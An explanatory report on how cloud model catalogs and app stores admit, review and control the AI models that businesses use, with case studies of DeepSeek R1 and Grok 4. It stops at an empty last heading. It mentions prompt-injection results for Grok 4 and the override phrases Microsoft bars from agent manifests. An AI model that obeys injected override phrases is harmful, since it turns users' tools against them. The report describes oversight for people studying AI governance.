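# Platform marketplaces as gatekeepers for the AI models that businesses use

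## How AI models reach business users and who can stop them

A platform marketplace is a public list of products that a platform's business customers can find, buy or install. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, list AI models in marketplaces called model catalogs. Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google Cloud has one too. Slack and Microsoft Teams, the collaboration suites where office staff message each other, list apps by outside companies, and many of those apps now send their users' text to an AI model. Apple and Google run similar app stores for phones. An employee who asks for a summary of a contract may therefore get it from a model whose developer has never dealt with the employer, because the model is supplied through a platform and often through an app maker as well.

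That position makes platforms look like natural gatekeepers. They could test a model before listing it, ask its developer for documents and promises, and withdraw it if it does harm. How far they can do so on each route depends on who runs the model, who can identify it, and who can cut off access to it.

### The routes

In most business use of a model, a program sends text through an application programming interface (API) to a server, which uses the model to compute an answer and sends it back. Engineers call this computation inference, and the company that runs the service is the endpoint operator. If a model is open-weight, anyone with the hardware can also download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it without an outside service. Middlemen operate in both arrangements, so a model can reach an employee by seven routes.

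| Route | Who runs the model | Who sees which model is in use | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer and the customer's programmers | The developer; the employer |
| Cloud model catalog | The cloud provider, the developer, or the customer on rented machines | The endpoint operator, the customer and usually the cloud provider | The endpoint operator; the cloud provider, through the account; the employer |
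| Listed app in a collaboration suite | Whichever supplier the app maker picks | The app maker and its supplier | The suite, by removing the app; the app maker; the supplier; the employer |
| Mobile or desktop app store | The app maker's supplier, or the device itself | The app maker and any supplier | The store, for new installations at least; the app maker; the supplier; the employer, on devices it manages |
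| API reseller | The reseller or a host behind it | The reseller, the host and the customer's programmers | The reseller; the host; the employer |
| Internal app | Whichever supplier the employer picks, or the employer | The employer and any supplier | The employer; the supplier; the suite, if the app runs inside one |
| Downloaded weights | The employer, on its own or rented machines | The employer | The employer; a cloud provider, if it rents out the machines |

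An API reseller sells access to many developers' models through one account and forwards each request to a company that runs the model. An internal app is an app that a company builds for its own staff and installs without listing it publicly. In the table, "sees" means only that a party knows the model's declared name. A supplier can declare one model and serve another, and detecting this requires testing.

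### Listing, hosting and operating

A hosted model runs on the platform's own infrastructure, while an integrated model runs elsewhere and an app on the platform calls it. A cloud provider can therefore measure a model it hosts and shut it down, but when a Slack app calls an outside model, Slack can inspect and control only the app.

Listing a model is different from hosting it, as Microsoft's Foundry catalog shows. The catalog has more than 1,900 models. Microsoft hosts and sells some of them under its own terms, but most come from partners and community contributors. Customers can use many of these models in one of two ways. In a serverless deployment, Microsoft hosts the model and acts as data processor, handling the customer's prompts and the model's output. With managed compute, the customer puts the model's weights on virtual machines rented from Microsoft by the hour. Customers can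 also download the files for open models and run them where Microsoft cannot see them.

Claude, Anthropic's model family, fits neither pattern. When Claude became generally available in Foundry, Microsoft announced that inference takes place in Azure, its cloud, but that Anthropic operates it and is the data processor. Customers can instead choose a version that runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that processing for this version may happen outside Azure. Both versions are billed through Azure, and a company can select Claude from Microsoft's list and sign in with a Microsoft account, but Anthropic runs the service that produces the answers.

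The company that operates a service decides when to retire the models on it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets retirement dates for the platforms that Anthropic operates, including Foundry, and requests to a model fail after its date. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud have their own schedules because Amazon and Google operate those services. A Claude model can therefore still be available in one catalog after it has been retired in another.

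Microsoft still has some control over access to Claude when the model runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure. According to a support answer on Microsoft Q&A, Anthropic handles prompts and outputs in that version, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the management of API access. Microsoft could therefore presumably block a customer before a request reached the model. It also records usage for each model, but it doesn't have the text of prompts and outputs, which would contain most of the evidence of harm.

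### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a place that enough traffic has to go through, where the operator can see and stop that traffic. Whether a marketplace is a chokepoint depends on how much AI model use goes through it, whether its operator can see which model is being used, and how easily users can bypass it.

#### How much use goes through the clouds

The best public figures on volume come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), the filing shows that the share of Anthropic's revenue from cloud marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. The figures for the years between come from a confidential draft that Reuters obtained. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an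 article for a Chinese financial news site that relays the Reuters report, puts the share at 32% in 2024 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, so the cloud portion was roughly $7.8 billion. The cloud share has nearly stopped rising, but cloud revenue in those six months was more than three times the total for the earlier twelve-month period.

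The 48% almost certainly covers January through June, although McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, assigns it to January through September. The accounts in the October filing stopped at June 30, and Anthropic added the third quarter a week later, as Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The figure is already dated, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone, $16.956 billion, was larger than in the six months before it.

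The 48% is a share of all revenue, including individual subscriptions, so the share for business use could be higher. *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, puts 2025 revenue at about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions. If every cloud sale was by usage, about 57% of usage-based revenue came through the clouds. Companies buy subscriptions too, so the clouds' share of revenue from business customers in 2025 was probably between 47% and 57%.

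Anthropic's accounting, by contrast, raises the cloud platforms' share of its revenue. It counts the full price of a cloud sale as revenue and treats the platform's cut, about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025, as a marketing cost. OpenAI, a rival developer, has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions, according to 龙. With the cut taken out of both the cloud sales and the total, the 2025 share falls from 47% to about 43%, which is still a near-even split.

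A harder problem is that revenue shows who paid and through whom, but not who used the model or who ran it. If a software company buys Claude from Anthropic and builds it into an app, that counts as a direct sale, even if thousands of other businesses use the app. For sales through Foundry, the cloud provider handles billing, but Anthropic runs the model. The 48% is therefore better evidence of the clouds' commercial reach than of their technical control.

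A single developer also doesn't represent the whole market. Google sells its own models in its own cloud, so its split must be very different from Anthropic's. A company that downloads open weights and runs them itself may pay no developer, so its use doesn't appear in anyone's sales figures.

#### Who can see, and who can go round

Together, the cloud catalogs do well on volume, at least for Claude. Each does less well individually, because the 48% is a sum across competing providers and a rule enforced by only one would cover only that provider's share. The catalogs also do well on visibility, because the cloud provider can see from per-model billing which model is used and how much, even when another company operates the endpoint.

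Getting around a catalog mostly takes paperwork. A customer that loses Claude in one cloud can open an account in another or buy from Anthropic directly, and its programmers then change an address, a key and perhaps some code. Microsoft's catalog does give satisfied customers reasons to stay. Qualifying companies can count Claude toward spending they have already promised Microsoft, as Tech Wire Asia noted, and the catalog works with the sign-in and access controls they already have. But these reasons would hold back few customers determined to keep a model that their cloud had dropped.

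The developer of a closed model, whose weights only it and its hosting partners hold, has more control over access than the cloud platforms do. It sees all the traffic on its own API, and it can refuse to supply the clouds if its contracts with them allow it. A customer it cuts off has no lawful copy to fall back on and must switch to another model, but the developer has no control over access to competitors' models.

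Operators of collaboration suites and app stores can see which apps a customer has installed, and their review rules may require app makers to declare their models. But they normally can't see the requests to those models, which go directly from the app maker's server to a supplier. These platforms are also easy to avoid, because an AI app can do most of what it does in Slack or on a phone in a web browser. Installation counts are a poor guide to how much text goes to each model, so volume is hard to judge.

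A reseller sees the name of the model in each request and can block it immediately, but the customer can then take the same request to another reseller or to the host behind the first one. Internal apps don't go through listing review, and how much use escapes review this way is a large question in itself. Downloaded weights fail all three tests for any platform. Once the files are on a company's own machines, even the model's developer can't see or stop their use.

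The employer is the only gatekeeper on every route. It can restrict which catalog models its staff may deploy, using tools such as Microsoft's Azure Policy. Some employers are stricter than the platforms. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how Anthropic processes the data. This is one anonymous remark, but it describes an employer blocking models without a platform's help. However, an employer can only forbid AI use that it knows about.

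### A meeting-notes app in Slack

A hypothetical but ordinary case shows how little each party may know. A company installs a meeting-notes app from Slack's marketplace. Staff post a meeting transcript in a channel, and the app, which has permission to read the channel, copies the transcript to its maker's server. The server sends the text to an API reseller with a request for a particular open-weight model. The reseller forwards the request to a cloud host, where the model writes the notes. The notes return along the same path, and the app posts them in Slack.

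| Party | What it can see | What it cannot ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | The app, its permissions, the transcript and the finished notes | The app maker's request to the reseller, and so the model |
| Reseller | The app maker's account, the model it asked for, the transcript and the notes | Which Slack customer the text came from, unless the transcript gives it away |
| Cloud host, if it runs the model as a service | The model, the text and the reseller's account | The app, the app maker and the employer |
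| Cloud host, if it only rents machines to the reseller | The reseller's account, the machine hours and the volume of traffic | The model and the text, without inspecting its tenant's machines |
| Employer | The listing, the permissions it granted, the notes and its contract with the app maker | The model, unless the app maker discloses it |

Monitoring its own network would not help the employer, because the app maker's server sends the request to the reseller. The model's developer does not see the request either, because it only published the weights and others run the model.

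The app maker can switch to a cheaper model by editing one setting on its server. The reseller sees a different model name in the next request and has no reason to object. In Slack, the app keeps the same name, permissions and kind of output, and the employer may notice only that the notes read a little differently. The app maker alone knows both which customers it serves and which model it has chosen for them.

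If the new model turned out to leak confidential text or invent decisions, Slack could remove the whole app but not just the model. The reseller could block the model, but the app maker could buy it elsewhere the same afternoon. If Slack removed the app, the app maker could still offer the same service on a website, where staff would paste in their transcripts by hand.

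## Admitting a model to a cloud catalog

A cloud provider can vet a model more thoroughly than Slack can, because it can test the model itself before customers use it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each sort the models in their catalogs into groups, which largely determine what the provider checks and what protection a customer gets by default.

### Microsoft Foundry

Any Foundry customer who searches the catalog and doesn't find a model can propose it by selecting "Request a model" and giving details. Microsoft doesn't explain how it decides on requests or how long a decision takes.

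Microsoft places each accepted model in one of two groups. It hosts, sells and supports the models "sold directly by Azure", reviews them internally against its responsible AI standards, and gives customers documents on their risks and limitations. The models "from partners and community" come from outside companies, research labs and individual contributors, and Microsoft says the providers typically validate these models themselves. Hundreds come from Hugging Face, a public repository where developers share models, and Hugging Face creates and maintains their listings.

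Microsoft describes its internal review without naming a test or a passing score. A customer can learn that Microsoft reviewed a model, but not what result would have kept it out of the catalog.

Partner and community models make up the vast majority of the catalog. Microsoft gives the catalog's total size as more than 1,900 models in its documentation but more than 11,000 on its product page. The smaller figure is probably out of date, since *Azure AI Foundry Models* (Moneypenny, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports more than 1,800 models in 2024 and more than 10,000 by May 2025.

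None of these sources gives a total for each group, but Microsoft's list of directly sold models gives a rough idea of that group's size. In May 2026, it had several dozen OpenAI models and 29 other entries: six each from DeepSeek and xAI, four each from Black Forest Labs and Cohere, three each from Mistral and Microsoft, two from Meta and one from Moonshot AI. Microsoft calls the list a selection, so the group may be larger. But even 100 models would be about 5% of a catalog of 1,900 and less than 1% of a catalog of 11,000.

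Microsoft labelled 21 of those 29 direct listings as previews, and on the same page it advises customers not to use preview models in production.

A model's fame or ability doesn't decide its group. Claude is in the partner group, as a Microsoft moderator confirmed on Microsoft Q&A in February 2026, so Microsoft promises less about its review of Claude than about its review of a small DeepSeek or Cohere model in the direct group.

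The default safeguards depend on how the customer deploys the model. For language models in serverless deployments, Microsoft switches on a filter called Azure AI Content Safety, which screens text for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The customer can switch it off when deploying the model or later. If the customer's program reaches the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, the filter runs only if the customer adds it separately. With managed compute, where the model runs on machines that the customer rents, the customer has to connect the filter. None of the four categories would cover a leaked contract or an invented decision in meeting notes.

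### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also has two groups of models. It runs the first, Bedrock's serverless models, itself. In December 2024 it added the second, Bedrock Marketplace, with more than 100 models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace brings over 100 models to Amazon Bedrock* (2024), customers deploy these on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, and choose the type and number of machines.

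Developers apply to Bedrock Marketplace by email. On its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, AWS asks them to describe the model, the kinds of data it handles and its "value proposition", and to include links such as API documentation. AWS doesn't ask for safety results at this stage or name any test it will run.

Amazon may well ask for more before it lists a model. It also requires companies that sell machine-learning products in AWS Marketplace, its general software store, to meet prerequisites that include registration, an account with the right permissions, a packaged model and a public storage location for the company's logo and any license agreement. These show who the seller is and whether the product can be delivered, but little about how the model behaves. Under AWS's *ML product lifecycle*, a product starts with "Limited" status, which allows testing through its listing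 page, and goes public after the seller asks AWS to make it visible to buyers.

AWS's *Subscribe to a model* explains that publicly available models on Bedrock Marketplace, such as those from Hugging Face, need no subscription. A proprietary model needs one, which sets out the developer's prices and license terms, but Bedrock starts it automatically when the customer first calls the model. Unless an employer has restricted access, a programmer could start using a newly listed model before anyone in purchasing had looked at it.

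Bedrock has its own filtering tool, Guardrails. AWS describes it as optional for Marketplace models and available only for those that work with Converse, one of Bedrock's standard interfaces. A customer who deploys an incompatible model needs another way to filter its inputs and outputs.

### Google Cloud

Google's catalog, Model Garden, contains its own models, models from partner companies and open models, including many from Hugging Face. C# Corner's *Google Cloud Expands Vertex AI with Self-Deployable Proprietary Models in Your VPC* put the catalog's size in 2025 at more than 200 foundation models, large models that customers can adapt to many tasks. Customers can run some partners' proprietary models inside their own private networks on Google's cloud.

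Google describes its checks in more detail than Microsoft or Amazon. According to Google Cloud's *Explore models*, the company scans featured partners' saved model files to make sure they are authentic. For Hugging Face models, it relies on scans by Hugging Face and an outside company. These scans check for malware, passwords or keys left in the files, and components that can run hidden code.

Google blocks any Hugging Face model that the scans find unsafe. It labels models that the scans find suspicious or that might be able to execute remote code, but customers can still deploy them. Google recommends a thorough review first.

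All these scans examine files, so a model that readily gave dangerous instructions could pass them if its files were authentic and free of malicious code. Google also tests and benchmarks the containers (software packages) it provides to run the models, but *Explore models* describes no safety test of a third-party model's answers.

Documentation also varies among Hugging Face models. According to Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models*, only some have verified deployment settings and a detailed model card, which describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails.

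Google lets an employer's administrator allow only the models that the employer has vetted and deny access to all others. The employer then has to vet the models itself or find someone else to do it.

### Who runs a listed model

After a model is admitted, whoever runs the endpoint controls the service behind the catalog entry. Google lets customers filter its catalog by whether Google, a partner or the customer manages the model. Customers can more easily miss who runs a model such as Claude, which appears under the same name in all three companies' catalogs.

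Anthropic handles the prompts and sets the retirement dates for Claude in Microsoft's Foundry, as Amazon and Google do for the versions they run. Microsoft therefore refers Claude customers to Anthropic's data processing addendum and commercial terms. A company that has approved Microsoft to handle its data can't assume this approval covers Claude, even though Microsoft's support staff will help with the model.

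The operator can also apply safeguards to every request. When Microsoft runs an endpoint, it can filter the text or add instructions that the customer can't remove. When Anthropic runs one, it can change the safeguards after the model enters the catalog, and a review before listing wouldn't cover the change. A customer that runs a model on rented machines has to decide which safeguards to add.

### DeepSeek R1

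On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Microsoft and Amazon had both listed it by the end of that month.

Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 through Bedrock Marketplace. Dify, which makes software for building AI apps, tells customers in its guide *Integrating AWS Bedrock Models (DeepSeek)* to search for R1 or one of its smaller "distilled" versions, click "Deploy" and complete the configuration.

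Microsoft offered R1 as a serverless model, with the content filter on by default. Microsoft's announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*, reports "rigorous red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, along with automated assessments of the model's behavior and extensive security reviews. It includes no results. Unless Microsoft had access to R1 before its release, it did all this in less than two weeks.

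Microsoft was more open about an updated version, R1-0528, which joined the direct group in June. *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2025) reported that researchers had found the new model scored lower than other models on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. The post suggested that customers use the content filter and run their own independent evaluations.

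According to the same warning, the new model's scores were in line with those of the original R1, so R1 had compared poorly as well. The January announcement had contained no such caution. Moneypenny didn't name the researchers or give their scores, so a customer couldn't tell from the post how large the gap was. Microsoft had also run its own safety evaluations of R1-0528, but the post didn't include the results. Still, in less than 36 hours, Microsoft had seen fourfold growth in deployments compared with R1.

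Chinese models have since become an ordinary part of Foundry's direct group. The May 2026 list had six DeepSeek models, including both versions of R1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It also included Alibaba's Qwen-32B, which customers could train further on their own data. Microsoft announced that month that DeepSeek V4 had joined the catalog. Google's catalog connects to Hugging Face, so Chinese open-weight models can enter it without a partnership between their developers and Google.

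### Grok in Foundry

Microsoft took much longer to admit Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had announced in May 2025 that the earlier Grok 3 would join the direct group. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Days earlier, the Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler remarks on the social network X.

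Microsoft spent July red-teaming Grok 4, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. One unnamed source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft then prepared a private preview instead of opening the model to all Foundry customers.

Grok 4 also did badly in an outside test by the security company SplxAI, which ran it without the protective instructions that a business might add. CyberScoop reported that it scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety, compared with 33% and 18% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Grok 4 followed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker slips commands into the text that a model reads. The test did not include Foundry's filters, which might have stopped some of the attacks.

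xAI supplied the missing safety document on August 20, six weeks after the release. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers tests of how often the model answered requests it should have refused, with and without jailbreaks. Microsoft may have insisted on the document before listing the model, but xAI could equally have published it for its own reasons.

Microsoft made Grok 4 available to Azure AI Foundry customers on September 29, 82 days after the model's release. It had opened a preview of the faster Grok 4 Fast models four days earlier (Moneypenny, 2025, *Announcing the Grok 4 Fast Models from xAI*). Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI for a month on "responsible design", including safety tests and compliance checks (*Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, 2025).

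Microsoft's catalog entry *Grok 4* (2025) describes the model as "less aligned" than the other directly sold models Microsoft had evaluated, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It tells customers to add safety instructions, use the content filter and test the model themselves before putting it into production.

*Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*, in Tom's Hardware, described the model as available to everyone, but Microsoft's list of direct models shows that customers have to register for access. In December 2025, one customer complained on Microsoft's support forum that the models were still missing after registration (Gusain, 2025, *grok-4 models*). That could have been a deliberate limit or an administrative delay.

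Microsoft changed its approach with later versions. In February, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced that Grok 4 had left preview and that Grok 4.1 Fast was joining the catalog. Microsoft's evaluations had again indicated higher risks than for other models on Azure. This time Microsoft attached a safety prompt, a set of instructions sent to the model with each request, which customers can't disable. Microsoft could do this because it runs the endpoint. According to the May 2026 list, customers had to register to use Grok 4 and a coding model, but not Grok 4.1 Fast or the newer Grok 4.20.

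Grok 4.3 entered the catalog in May 2026 as a preview in the direct group. Microsoft's catalog entry, *grok-4.3*, calls the model "less safe" than others in the group and reports significantly higher jailbreak success rates. Microsoft now requires customers to use both safety instructions and the content filter, whereas the Grok 4 entry said only that they "should". It also warns that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

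The wait for Grok 4.6 was much shorter than for Grok 4. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released the model on August 12, 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), a log of changes to the developer's website, dates the Foundry announcement to August 26, two weeks later. Microsoft's *grok-4.6* entry lists the model in the direct group.

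Microsoft's announcements and catalog entries show the dates, the poor evaluations and the conditions it imposed, but not why Grok 4 took 82 days. The safety work is the most likely reason. Microsoft included Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 among the models "sold directly by Azure" despite their poor results, so that label is a sign that Microsoft has reviewed a model, but not that the model did well.

### The three catalogs compared

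In this table, "not stated" means not stated in the companies' public descriptions of their catalogs. The companies may set further conditions in seller agreements or private talks with developers.

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud Model Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a model | Any customer | Developers, for Bedrock Marketplace | Not stated |
| What the platform asks for first | Details of the model | A description, data types, value proposition and links | Not stated |
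| Main groups | Sold directly by Azure; partners and community | Serverless; Bedrock Marketplace | Google's own; partners'; open models |
| Published size | More than 1,900 or more than 11,000, depending on the page; no total for each group | More than 100 in Bedrock Marketplace | More than 200 foundation models in 2025 |
| Checks before listing | Internal review of direct models; providers typically validate the rest | Not stated for Bedrock Marketplace | File scans for partner and Hugging Face models |
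| Safety score needed for entry | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Default safeguards | Content filter on serverless language models, with an opt-out; a fixed safety prompt on Grok 4.1 Fast | None stated for Bedrock Marketplace; Guardrails optional on compatible models | Block on Hugging Face models that scans find unsafe; warning labels on suspicious ones |
| Who runs Claude | Anthropic | Amazon | Google, in the Google-managed version |

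## Reviewing apps that call an AI model

Slack, Microsoft Teams and the phone app stores can't test a model that runs on someone else's server, so they review the app that calls it. They check what data the app can access, the promises in its privacy policy, whether it works and sometimes how secure it is. They could also ask the developer to name the model, report any change of model and show the results of a safety test. Slack requires developers to name the model but accepts vague answers.

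### Slack's review

A developer can't submit a new app to Slack's marketplace until at least ten active workspaces have installed it. A workspace is an organization's or team's area in Slack, and it counts as active if someone has used it in the past 28 days. Slack's documents give different minimums because the figure has changed twice. Slack (2023) set it at ten, Slack (2025) lowered it to five starting August 11 of that year, and Slack (2026) restored it to ten as of July. The app must now keep at least ten active workspaces throughout the review.

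Slack introduced the ten-workspace minimum to make sure developers test an app outside the workspace where they built it. But it means staff in ten workspaces may be using an app before anyone at Slack has looked at it, and Slack says it can't ensure the data security of apps outside its marketplace.

Slack's review can take almost three months. Slack first runs automated tests, and the developer has to fix any problems before submitting the app. In the preliminary review, which takes up to ten business days, Slack's staff read the listing, check its links and look at the developer's reason for requesting each permission, or "scope". If the submission fails any check, they return it and the developer loses its place in the queue.

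The functional review takes up to ten weeks for a new app. A reviewer installs the app and tries its features, using test accounts that the developer supplies. According to Slack's *FAQ* (2025), the team also tests whether the app encrypts its connections and whether it verifies that incoming requests come from Slack. The team checks that the app asks only for the data it needs.

Slack describes its vetting of apps as a "moment-in-time review" and says it doesn't review code. Developers supply and certify the security and compliance details in their own listings. Slack sometimes adds a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the app, but it shares the report only with the developer, not with employers choosing an app.

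A review like this can reveal little about a model. A reviewer who gave the meeting-notes app a sample transcript would notice blank or garbled notes, but would probably not catch a model that invented a decision in one meeting out of fifty.

### Slack's rules for AI apps

Slack told customers in a help article that AI apps go through the same review process as any other app, a statement missing from a later version. AI apps do follow the same submission steps, but Slack's *Submission guidelines and requirements* adds conditions for them. Developers must warn users that the output may be inaccurate. They can't let AI make decisions with legal, medical or similarly significant effects unless a person reviews those decisions, or let it categorize users by protected characteristics in a way that could cause harm.

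Slack also does an "enhanced review" of apps that request broad access to a workspace. The permissions that trigger it include reading message history and files, so the meeting-notes app would probably need one. Slack says the review is meant to reduce the risk of unexpected behavior, but it doesn't say what the reviewers do differently.

Slack's firmest AI rule, in its developer policy, prohibits using data from Slack to train a large language model (LLM) "under any circumstances" (Slack, 2024). Slack added those words in December 2024 and described them as a clarification of existing guidelines.

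The same policy prohibits sharing data with third parties under any circumstances. Taken literally, that would stop the meeting-notes app from sending a transcript to a model supplier. Slack evidently doesn't apply the rule that way, because its listings have fields for the subcontractors and models an app uses.

Slack can't watch for breaches of the training ban, because once a transcript reaches the app maker's server, only the app maker and its suppliers know whether anyone keeps it for training. Slack can ask the app maker for proof of compliance, audit the app and remove it, but to catch a breach it needs a reason to suspect one or an audit that happens to check how transcripts are used.

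The help article also says that the LLM doesn't retain customers' data, because the app sends it only for a single request. That is true of the model itself, since answering a request doesn't change its weights. But the company running the model can still log the request, and Slack separately requires developers to disclose how long users' data is kept.

### How precisely developers name their models

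Slack requires the developer of an AI app to disclose which model it uses, how long users' data is kept and how the LLM uses it, whether customers share infrastructure, and where the processing takes place. Customers can read the answers under "Security & Compliance" on the app's listing page, but some answers are much more useful than others.

In the Slack listing for its *ChatGPT* app, OpenAI names the model only as "OpenAI". Its entries for data retention, infrastructure and location all link to its list of subcontractors.

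The company behind an assistant called Teamate is more helpful. Slack's *Teamate* listing names "OpenAI GPT and AWS Claude models", and the company explains that the Claude models run on Amazon Bedrock and that all processing takes place in the United States. An employer can tell from this which companies handle its text, but not which GPT or Claude model writes the answers.

Seismic, which makes sales software, gave an exact model version, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, in its Slack listing. Slack published all three answers, but only this one would let an employer look up test results for the model.

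Some apps offer so many models that naming one would tell users little. The app in Slack's *Plug and AI* listing offers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and more than 300 other models, and users can switch between them mid-conversation. A reviewer who spent an hour on each model would need more than seven working weeks.

### Changes after listing

Slack locks an app's configuration when the developer publishes the app. To change its features, permissions or settings, the developer must resubmit it, and the functional review of a published app takes up to six weeks. Slack handles small edits to text and links faster. Slack asks for a video demonstration or a test copy of the app if the developer adds a function or a permission, but not if the developer changes the description, the price or an existing server address.

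Slack doesn't list a change of model in either group, but its developer policy requires a new review for any change to an app's "look, feel, function, operation or disclosures". A new model could count as a change in operation, and it would change the disclosures if the developer had named the old one. Seismic would have to correct its listing if it replaced GPT-4o mini, while a listing that names only "OpenAI" would stay accurate if one OpenAI model replaced another. The more precisely a developer names its model, the more often it has to return to Slack for review, which gives developers a reason to be vague.

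Locking the configuration doesn't prevent a change of model either, because the app maker can still switch models on its own server. Slack regularly audits listed apps, but a switch would be hard to spot without specialized tests.

Slack has more control when an outside app supplies tools to Slackbot, Slack's own assistant. These apps connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools and data. Slack requires the developer to own or control the MCP server's domain, describe each tool accurately and label it as read-only or able to make changes. Slackbot uses the descriptions to decide when to call a tool, so a misleading description could lead it to take the wrong action. Slack can reject an app if its descriptions are vague or misleading.

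### Microsoft Teams and Copilot agents

Microsoft reviews Teams apps together with agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. These agents are AI apps that answer questions or carry out tasks, sometimes by using other software. The rules are in the marketplace certification policies from Microsoft (2024). The document covers newer products such as Agent 365, so Microsoft has probably revised it since 2024.

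A Teams app with AI-generated content must not produce harmful or offensive material. It must give users a way to report such material to the developer, who must act on reports promptly. The developer must describe the AI functions before a customer acquires the app, and the app must prompt users to check its output. Microsoft lists AI-generated content without safeguards as a common reason apps fail review.

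These are conditions for publication. Microsoft divides its Teams Store guidelines into "Must fix" and "Good-to-fix", and a developer can publish an app without addressing the "Good-to-fix" items.

Microsoft's rules for Copilot agents are more detailed. Agents should answer within nine seconds and must ask the user's permission before they call an outside server. An agent's manifest, the file that describes it to Microsoft's software, can't contain phrases such as "ignore" or "new instructions", or hidden unusual characters. Attackers use both for prompt injection.

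Agents must also comply with "Responsible AI checks". Microsoft describes these checks for declarative agents, which are instructions that customize Copilot and rely on the models Microsoft supplies. Microsoft checks the manifest when the developer publishes the agent and runs further checks when someone uses it. An agent can fail if it encourages harmful actions, provokes arguments, tries to get around the model's guidelines or violates copyright.

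Microsoft's example is CityRanker, an imaginary travel assistant. Its developer has instructed it to persuade users to hate low-ranked cities and to suggest that they join violent groups in other cities. Microsoft blocks the agent and asks the developer to revise its name, description and instructions.

That check makes sense for a declarative agent, because the instructions are much of what the developer contributes. It is less useful for a custom engine agent, whose developer can bring their own model and keep the instructions on their own server. Microsoft requires these agents to label every response as AI-generated and to include citations and a feedback button. A reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that the citations are there, but checking whether they support the answers takes much longer.

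Microsoft comes closest to requiring a safety test in its Security Store, which sells products for cybersecurity teams. Agents there must pass tests for responsible AI, function and quality. Microsoft doesn't publish the questions or the pass mark in its policies.

Microsoft does not ask for the name of the underlying model in any of its rules for Teams apps and Copilot agents. Developers must complete a "publisher attestation", which Microsoft describes as a self-service set of questions about their security practices. Those who seek the optional Microsoft 365 Certification must also report significant changes after they are certified, but Microsoft doesn't specify in its marketplace policies whether a new model counts as one.

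Microsoft (2026) announced a feature that will give employers some help in using this information by scoring Teams apps and agents against each employer's own security, privacy and compliance requirements. It should save administrators a lot of reading, but it can't score an app on its AI model if nobody has asked the developer to name that model.

### Google and Apple

Google reviews apps before it lists them publicly in the Google Workspace Marketplace, which serves companies that use Gmail, Google Docs and its other office software. It checks access to data most closely. Apps that request the most sensitive permissions, such as reading a user's Gmail, may need a security assessment by an outside company.

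Google's rule on training is narrower than Slack's. Developers can't use data from Google's Workspace interfaces to develop, improve or train "generalized" AI models. They could still train a model on one user's data to serve that user, which Slack's wording would prohibit.

Apple added AI to its rules on personal data in November 2025. Under its App Review Guidelines, an app must clearly disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. A developer could presumably comply by naming the company that receives the data, without saying which of its models the app uses. The rule also covers only personal data, so it wouldn't apply to an app that sent a model supplier a confidential price list with nobody's name in it.

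Google Play, Google's store for Android apps, has had a policy on AI-generated content since early 2024. The policy makes developers responsible for preventing prohibited content and requires apps to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. When Google introduced the policy, it excluded productivity apps that use AI only to improve an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts. Many of the AI features that office workers use on their phones would fall under that exclusion.

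Google has come closer than Apple to asking for evidence about a model. In guidance published in June 2024, it told developers of AI apps to test their tools and models thoroughly and to document the tests, because Google might ask to see them. But it didn't make the test results a condition of listing.

### How well store review has worked

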